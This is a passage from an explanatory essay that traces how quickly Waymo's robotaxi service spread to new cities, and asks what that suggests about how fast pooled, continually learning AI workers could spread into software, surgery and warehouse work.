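| San Antonio | 2025 | late 2025 | February 2026 | 2 to 3 | dozens |
| Orlando | 2025 | late 2025 | February 2026 | 2 to 3 | over 50 |
| Nashville | 2025 | early 2026 | April 2026 | about 2 | over 100 |
| Denver | 2025 | summer 2026 | September 2026 | under 2 | dozens |
| San Diego | 2025 | summer 2026 | September 2026 | under 2 | dozens |
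| Tampa | 2025 | summer 2026 | September 2026 | under 2 | dozens |

The time between removing the driver and carrying the public fell from almost three years in Phoenix to under two months in the newest cities. Waymo also shortened the invitation-only period, from more than five months in Dallas, nearly six in Houston and almost eight in San Antonio to about six weeks in San Diego and Tampa.

The earlier stage, driving with a specialist at the wheel, has shortened much less. Waymo began testing in Los Angeles in the autumn of 2022 and started carrying the public there about 17 months later. The same steps took about a year in Denver and ten months in Tampa. The wait from first test to first passenger has fallen by about a third since Los Angeles, and most of the remaining wait comes before the specialist leaves the car.

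Counting cities also exaggerates how widely the policy is used. The five cities that opened before 2026 still had more than four-fifths of the cars in September. The newest cities had a few dozen cars each, serving 50 or 60 square miles, compared with 350 square miles in Phoenix.

### What Waymo repeats in each city

In each new city, Waymo maps the streets, drives them with specialists aboard, gives its own employees driverless rides, invites some of the public and finally lets anyone book. It also has to find depots where it can charge, clean and repair the cars. A car in California covers about 170 miles a day, so an electric one needs charging about once a day. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers, in the US and elsewhere, to deal with its cars, and each new city has more to train. Some places, such as San Diego, also require a permit. Las Vegas had driverless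 cars in July but didn't open with the other three cities, so something other than the driving probably delayed it.

Much of this repetition is checking, because the company needs evidence that the policy works on local streets even if the policy needs no change. For example, Waymo's cars had already carried passengers on California freeways when it opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, but it still announced that it would run driverless tests on Dallas freeways before offering freeway rides there. It was also testing separately at Love Field airport. Premise 4 therefore has to come true again, on a smaller scale, in every city.

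Snow will probably require new driving skill as well as new checks. It hides lane markings, lengthens stopping distances and can cover the sensors. Waymo has tested in snowy places for years, but its many driverless miles come from cities that get almost no snow. Denver is its first public market with regular snowfall, and service there is just entering its first winter. Waymo also plans to serve Minneapolis, Chicago, Detroit and Boston, so having to stop service whenever it snows would be a serious limitation.

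London and Tokyo are on the same list. Traffic there keeps to the left, which reverses the direction of roundabouts, the side oncoming cars are on, and which turns cross their path. Herger also names Canada, Singapore, South Korea, France, Germany, Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands among the countries Waymo is planning for. In Germany, Waymo was to start by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, as it does in American cities (AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026)).

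### A better policy or a bigger budget

Waymo opened in nine cities in 2026, after opening in five over about the previous five years. Its driving policy may have become general enough to need little local work, or the company may just have had more money and people to do that work in more places at once.

Money and staff better explain the number of launches. Waymo opened four cities on one day in February and three on another in September, and each needed its own cars, depot and test drivers for months beforehand. The company raised $5.6 billion in 2024, before it began testing in most of these places, and has raised far more since. It also chose convenient places, since six of the nine cities are in Texas and Florida, where rules are lighter than in California, and those six have mild winters and mostly wide roads.

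A larger budget explains the shorter interval less well. More test cars can cover a city's streets sooner, but they don't by themselves make it safe to admit the public two months after removing the driver. The company also has to expect few surprises. Waymo had reason to by late 2025, because its policy had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver and had crashed at broadly similar rates in five quite different markets. Recent models, which are larger and trained on more data, probably helped too, since they cope better with situations unlike any recorded in one city.

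In one week of October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its existing service areas, about a sixth of the total area it served in September. This is stronger evidence for the policy, because a company can't expand that much in a week just by hiring, although Waymo had probably been mapping and testing the new streets for months.

A third possibility, which Waymo prefers, is that the organisation learns from opening each city. When it removed the safety drivers in Miami, it credited "the definitive playbook for operating autonomous fleets" (*Waymo removes safety drivers in Miami ahead of 2026 launch* (2025)). An organisation that has opened ten cities knows how to negotiate for depots, train firefighters and schedule tests. Most of that knowledge is in its employees' heads and has to be passed on person to person, much as a taxi driver's knowledge does.

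The best evidence of how well driving skill transfers between cities would be the crash rate in a new city's first few million miles, compared with the rate in Phoenix or San Francisco over the same period. Waymo's published totals leave out the cities it opened in 2026, so nobody outside the company can make that comparison yet. Denver and London will also test transfer, because money alone can't make the cars able to drive on snow or on the left. If Denver's cars keep running through the winter and London opens to the public within a year or so of its first driverless drives, much of the driving policy must have carried over. If each city takes as long as Phoenix did, the quick openings of 2026 owed more to Waymo choosing cities similar to those where it already operated.

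## What the case shows about how fast copied AI skill spreads

AI forecasters argue about robotaxis because robotaxi fleets already pool experience the way they expect future AI workers to. Some think such workers would improve extremely fast. Others expect many years to pass between an impressive demonstration and a useful service, as happened with robotaxis.

### AI workers that learn together

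*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) argues that AI could improve quickly once it can learn on the job. Patel thought the language models of June 2025 lacked this ability, called continual learning. He compared them to a line of saxophone students who each make one attempt and leave written notes for the next, and said no notes would let the last student play well. With continual learning, he argued, models could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", which people can't do. One AI would in effect be learning every job at once, and might soon become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without better algorithms. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared Patel's view of the obstacle,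 while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described how the pooling might work, crediting the idea to the researcher Beren Millidge. Many agents would do jobs, and a central model would then train on what they had all learned. A robotaxi company does much the same with its recordings. Pooling is attractive because it is fast. A million copies working for one day gather about 2,700 years of experience.

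However, Patel expects each additional copy to contribute less. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, he wrote, but the millionth would probably see little that was important and that the others had missed. If consulting followed the curve that Zheng and colleagues fitted to driving models, going from a thousand copies to a million would divide the error by 3.7, which is a little over half a "nine" in Karpathy's terms.

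What the copies learn also has to be combined. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel distinguishes updating one customer's copy from merging many differently updated copies into one model. He thinks merging may be harder but expects researchers to manage it. Customers may also refuse to let a model train on their work, much as Waymo, Cruise and Zoox kept their recordings from one another. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who agree and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who don't. Waymo never faced such refusals within its own fleet, because it owns the cars.

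A model that changed every day would have no finished version to test before release, so Patel suggests that governments inspect AI companies monthly or quarterly instead. A fault like Waymo's school-bus one, which arrived in an update that had gone through the usual release checks, could spread between inspections. An AI company that checked each day's learning as carefully as Waymo checks its releases could spread that learning only as fast as it could check it.

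### The case for expecting slow progress

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor draw a general rule from self-driving cars, where safety limited how fast the loop of driving and collecting data could run. Where errors are serious and engineers can't easily simulate the task, the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. They apply this even to booking travel and answering customers' complaints, where mistakes are much less serious than a crash but still too serious for a company to let an agent learn freely by trial and error. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn separately inside each one, and privacy rules can keep those lessons from being shared.

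In one example from medicine, the software company Epic made a tool to warn hospitals that a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. An early Waymo model trained to imitate recorded driving had a similar flaw, because it learned to stop at stop signs only if the car was already slowing down. Both systems relied on a clue that was present in the recorded data but missing when the software was needed.

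Karpathy told Patel that failures in production software, the code that runs real services, can be as serious as failures in driving. A security hole can expose the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. Patel said human drivers make about one mistake every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and noted that a coding agent would do seven years of work much faster than a person. At 2,000 working hours a year, seven years is 14,000 hours. A thousand copies running day and night at a human pace would do that much work in 14 hours. If each copy made only one serious mistake per 14,000 hours, like a careful human engineer, the thousand together would still make one or two a day.

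Some sceptics go further and treat the slow arrival of robotaxis as evidence that AI with general human abilities is a long way off. They reason that driving is much narrower than all human work, so AI that was close to doing everything should have mastered it already. They also point out that Tesla had an enormous fleet to learn from and still needed people in its cars, and that carmakers once forecast driverless cars as confidently as AI companies now forecast general AI.

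Part of that evidence is out of date. Tesla has since run cars with nobody aboard in several cities, and Waymo has grown from five cities to fourteen. The sceptics also cited Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025, which did not come true by then. But Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September. The figure covers only one AI company, and its engineers still direct and review the work, so this is closer to supervised driving than to a robotaxi. Tesla's supervised miles also grew very quickly, years before it could take the person out of the car.

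The sceptics' assumption that driving is easy for AI is also weak. Christiano argued in 2023 that driving could be as hard to automate as engineering or science, because humans evolved to be excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly. Anthropic's figure fits his view better than the sceptics' view.

### What sets driving apart

Christiano had just lost his bets on ten cities when he wrote that. He thought it a mistake to conclude from one example that reliability would hold back AI everywhere. Driving depends unusually on vigilance, he argued, because most minutes are easy and the driver mainly has to avoid failing in the rare dangerous ones. Software engineers can test their code and think before they release it. In many jobs, exceptional moments matter more as chances to do something valuable than as chances to fail. He did keep one general lesson, that the gap between "pretty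 good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than it looks from outside, and he expected this to hold throughout machine learning.

Losing the bet changed Christiano's forecasts only a little, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that in 2016 someone was split evenly between his 60% chance of ten cities by 2023 and a sceptic's 10%. The failure was 90% likely on the sceptic's view and 40% likely on Christiano's, so it was 2.25 times as likely if the sceptic was right. Afterwards the person should give the sceptic's view 69%, up from 50%. That is a real change, but it falls far short of refuting Christiano's view. The evidence also concerns driving, so applying it to other work means assuming that work resembles driving. In 2023 Christiano still gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would be as economically important as cheap simulations of human experts.

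Patel suggested to Karpathy that other work might be automated faster than driving, partly because robotaxi developers spent much of their time on reliable perception and common sense, which general models now supply to some extent. Moving such a model into a new kind of work, he said, might be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, "hard but not like a 10-year-long task". Karpathy doubted that general models supply that much without further work. If Patel's analogy is right, the wait for each new kind of work might be about a year, as in Waymo's newest cities.

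A robotaxi also has to react within a fraction of a second using the computer on board, which limits the size of its driving policy. An AI accountant can take a minute to think and run in a large data centre. Karpathy mostly agreed, but said that AI doing office work for millions of people would also have to answer reasonably fast, because serving them all would take a huge amount of computing.

Cost is another difference, which Karpathy conceded almost completely when he said that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". One more copy of a language model costs far less than one more car. Training costs also matter less when a company can spread them over more use. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Spread over a year of Waymo's rides, at 650,000 a week, $10 billion would come to about $300 a ride, compared with $10 a session over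 a billion chatbot sessions.

Karpathy still thought driving was a useful analogy for everything around the technology, such as law, insurance and public opinion. Protesters have put traffic cones on Waymo cars to stop them, and he asked what the equivalent would be in other industries.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a 2025 commentary on the interview, is more optimistic about robotaxis themselves, comparing them to Covid-19 in January 2020, when case numbers were tiny but growing exponentially. In April 2025, Waymo was giving 250,000 of the roughly 100 million weekly ride-hailing trips in the United States, and the commentary cites a projection of about 1.5 million a week for the end of 2026. Growth has been much slower than that. In September 2026, Waymo was probably giving no more than 650,000 rides a week, about 0.65% of the commentary's total. A robotaxi fleet is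 unlikely to grow the way a virus does because it has to add cars and depots.

### Twenty hours of practice

Patel thinks AI mainly lacks sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of a given amount of data. His 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, contrasts Waymo and Tesla with a teenager who can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He says the companies needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's nearly two decades of seeing, moving and dealing with people are counted, as critics of the comparison often say they should be.

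That ratio depends heavily on what counts as data. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. Waymo's 2025 scaling study trained models on 447,000 hours of human driving, about five times as much. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles took about 22 million hours at the study's average speed of 12.5 mph, more than 200 times the 16-year total. Tesla's customers have driven 13 billion supervised miles, which at 30 mph is about 4,600 times that total, although Tesla trains on only part of this driving. Patel's range fits Tesla's total driving but is much too high for Waymo's study, whose models predicted traffic and were not complete driving systems.

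The gap remains, though. Hardly any of a teenager's 93,000 hours are spent driving. Nobody has yet built a general learner that can watch the world for 16 years and then learn to drive in 20 hours. Such a learner might work but be too big for a car's computer.

Patel also argues that making today's models bigger can't close the gap. He uses the same kind of formula as Waymo's scaling study, in which A/N^α shrinks as the model grows and B/D^β shrinks as the data grow. In Chinchilla, a well-known study of language models, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28. When a developer divides a training budget between parameters and data in the best way, A/N^α equals β/α times B/D^β. An infinitely large model would remove the A term, so it could reach the same loss with less data, by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With Chinchilla's numbers this factor is about 8.5, well short of a thousand. The calculation applies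 only to models trained in the present way, so a new learning method could do better.

Robotaxi fleets had the pooling Patel describes but not the efficient learner. Their record is good evidence that pooling doesn't quickly make up for inefficient learning, but weak evidence about AI that learns as well as a person, because nobody has put such a system in a car. Premise 4 would still have to hold for that system. Examiners give teenagers a licence after a short road test because they have long experience of how people drive after passing it. They have no such experience with a new kind of AI, and would probably want evidence from a great many miles.

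### Software, surgery and warehouses

The table compares driving with three other tasks, scoring each feature from 1 (slows the spread of a copied skill) to 5 (speeds it up). The scores are rough judgements. Adding them up would be misleading, because a single feature with a very low score can be enough to slow the spread.

| Task | Cost of an error | Quality of simulation | Ease of checking | Hardware per copy |
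|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a robotaxi | 1: can kill people | 3: good for ordinary traffic | 2: years for deaths | 2: a car |
| Writing software with automatic tests | 4: usually small before release | 5: the program itself can run | 4: minutes, for what the tests cover | 5: a share of a server |
| Surgery | 1: can kill the patient | 2: living tissue is hard to model | 3: weeks or months per patient | 1: a robot, an operating theatre and staff |
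| Running a warehouse | 4: usually a wrong or damaged parcel | 3: good for routes, weaker for handling objects | 5: seconds, by scanning | 2: robots, and often a changed building |

Software with automatic tests comes closest to the conditions in which AlphaZero learned chess in hours. A failed test shows at once that something is wrong, so premise 3 (turning experience into better performance) holds well. Premise 5 (rapid spread) also holds well, because another copy needs only computing power and a company can usually undo a bad change. Premise 1 (one learner for all) holds inside a company but less well between companies that keep their code private.

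Much of premise 4 also applies to AI agents. By the formula RAND used for road deaths, an agent must complete about 30,000 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000. At ten minutes a task, a thousand machines could run them in five hours. But the result covers only faults that the tests can detect, the same limitation Koopman pointed out in driving simulators.

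Premise 2 (meeting the rare cases) fails for software that attackers can reach. A road hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles stays that rare however badly a car handles it, but an attacker who finds the one input in a billion that breaks a program can send it as often as they like. Karpathy's comparison with driving therefore fits banking systems and hospital records much better than it fits a company's internal tools, which are closer to Christiano's description of engineers checking their work.

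Surgery seems to meet most of the premises less well than driving does. Premise 1 would hold only if hospitals shared recordings of patients, and a surgical robot could gather experience for premises 2 and 3 only as fast as patients and regulators accepted the risk. Premise 5 hardly applies, because each extra copy needs an operating theatre and a team of nurses.

Premise 4 might be easier to meet in surgery than on the road, because serious operations are much more dangerous than driving. If one patient in 1,000 dies from a two-hour operation, that is one death per 2,000 hours of surgery. American driving causes about one death per 3 million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 mph, so each hour of surgery would provide about 1,500 times as much evidence about deaths. A robot would pass RAND's test by doing 3,000 operations without a death. A robot only as good as a surgeon would have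 a 5% chance of passing. Ten robots could do that many operations in a year if each did 300. The hard part would be showing that the robots' patients were as ill as the surgeons' patients, and persuading the first few hundred to take part.

One company often owns many similar warehouses and controls what happens inside them, so premises 1 and 2 carry over well. Premise 4 is also easy to meet, except where robots work close to people. If a human picks the wrong item once in 1,000 times, a robot needs 3,000 correct picks in a row to pass the same test, which takes ten hours at 300 picks an hour. A robot that runs into trouble can also usually stop and wait for help, whereas a stopped robotaxi can block a freeway.

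Premise 3 is much weaker there. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough to teach AI complex, open-ended physical work. Sorting identical boxes is far easier, so robots will probably spread through the most uniform warehouses first.

Premise 5 may take a long time to come true even after robots can handle the objects. Narayanan and Kapoor note that factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners rebuilt them around production lines and reorganised the work. Similarly, a company with hundreds of warehouses designed for human workers could copy a better picking policy to its robots overnight but still take many years to rebuild the aisles.
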